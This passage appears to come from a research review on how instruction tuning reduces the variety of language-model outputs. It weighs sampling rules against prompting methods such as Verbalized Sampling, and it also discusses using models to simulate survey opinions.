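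Jiang and colleagues tested the sampling rule min-p and concluded from its failure that lasting solutions have to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling rule can't show that prompts would fail too. They add that min-p's failure was to be expected, because human ratings collected by its own developers show no gain in variety over ordinary sampling.

Karouzos and colleagues studied training stages and reached a similar conclusion to Jiang's, that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also found simple changes to sampling and prompts insufficient, in tests on book reviews and computer code. Zhang and colleagues, however, conclude that prompts can recover much of the variety. They had successive versions of Tülu 3 70B continue poems. When they asked for one answer at a time, variety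 fell from 20.8% after SFT to 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed around 30% throughout, about two-thirds of the base model's 45.4%.

Karouzos and colleagues sent each prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. Their only change was to make the Olmo 3 Think models skip their written reasoning. The final answers remained just as alike on nearly every task, while accuracy on mathematics and programming fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. This is good evidence that the reasoning format did not make the answers alike. The researchers didn't try prompts that ask for different answers, so we can learn little about such prompts from this experiment.

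The measurements also differ. Sixteen separate replies show how much answers would vary among 16 users who typed the same request. A list only shows the variety one user gets from a model that can avoid repeating what it has just written. Even if each list is varied, different users could get much the same list.

The disagreement is over whether the alternatives are still in the trained model. The Tülu result suggests that many are. So do Fortier and colleagues' base models, since a short change in the prompt made their metaphors more or less varied. The claim by Karouzos and colleagues is wrong for Tülu 3 70B if it means that no prompt can help, but it is compatible with everything Zhang and colleagues found if it means that users who ask in the ordinary way will keep getting similar answers.

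Model size may matter too, because the Olmo models had only 7 billion parameters and Verbalized Sampling helps large models more. A direct test would be to give the Olmo 3 checkpoints the Verbalized Sampling prompt, draw one answer from each of 16 lists, and compare those 16 answers with ordinary replies.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* recommends asking models for distributions, which can be useful now. It predicts that a lasting fix will come from changes to training objectives, such as rewarding groups of answers instead of single ones.

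### Who gets the variety

Prompting for variety mostly benefits people who know to ask for it. Suppose 90% of ordinary replies about time compare it to a river, and one user in ten switches to a prompt that spreads replies evenly over ten images, including the river. The river's share across all users falls only to 82%, a change that a teacher reading a class's homework would hardly notice.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies could make the change for everyone by rewriting prompts or adding instructions that users never see. But if every user gets the same instruction, their answers may change in the same way. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* criticises existing methods for giving everyone who asks similar questions the same type of "creativity", and for starting to produce repeated answers before someone doing a long search has seen enough.

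A program that picks at random from the list preserves its variety, but people who pick their favourite may end up with the same common answer again, especially if they share the preference for familiar text that Zhang and colleagues found in raters.

### Opinions on request

A model can list five views on immigration without holding any of them, and it may still give its usual answer when it isn't asked for a list. Whether that matters depends on the use. Someone preparing for a debate needs each position stated as its supporters would state it, and a model can do that well without holding the position. A user who wants advice on a contested question is also better served by the whole list than by one view from it. But a researcher simulating a survey needs the views to occur as often as they do among people.

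*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* includes a second method for simulating respondents, which kept each person's description the same but shuffled the answer options, reworded the question and moved the description within the prompt. The error against the Pew results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. It is hard to call an answer a position if it changes with the order of the options. But the changes in answers weren't just noise, because the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans also followed the real gap more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

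The prompts therefore drew out something the model had learned about how groups differ, but they didn't give any simulated person a stable opinion. Consistent answers to related questions and approval from people who hold the view would be better signs of a stable view. Stray and colleagues' method could measure that approval.
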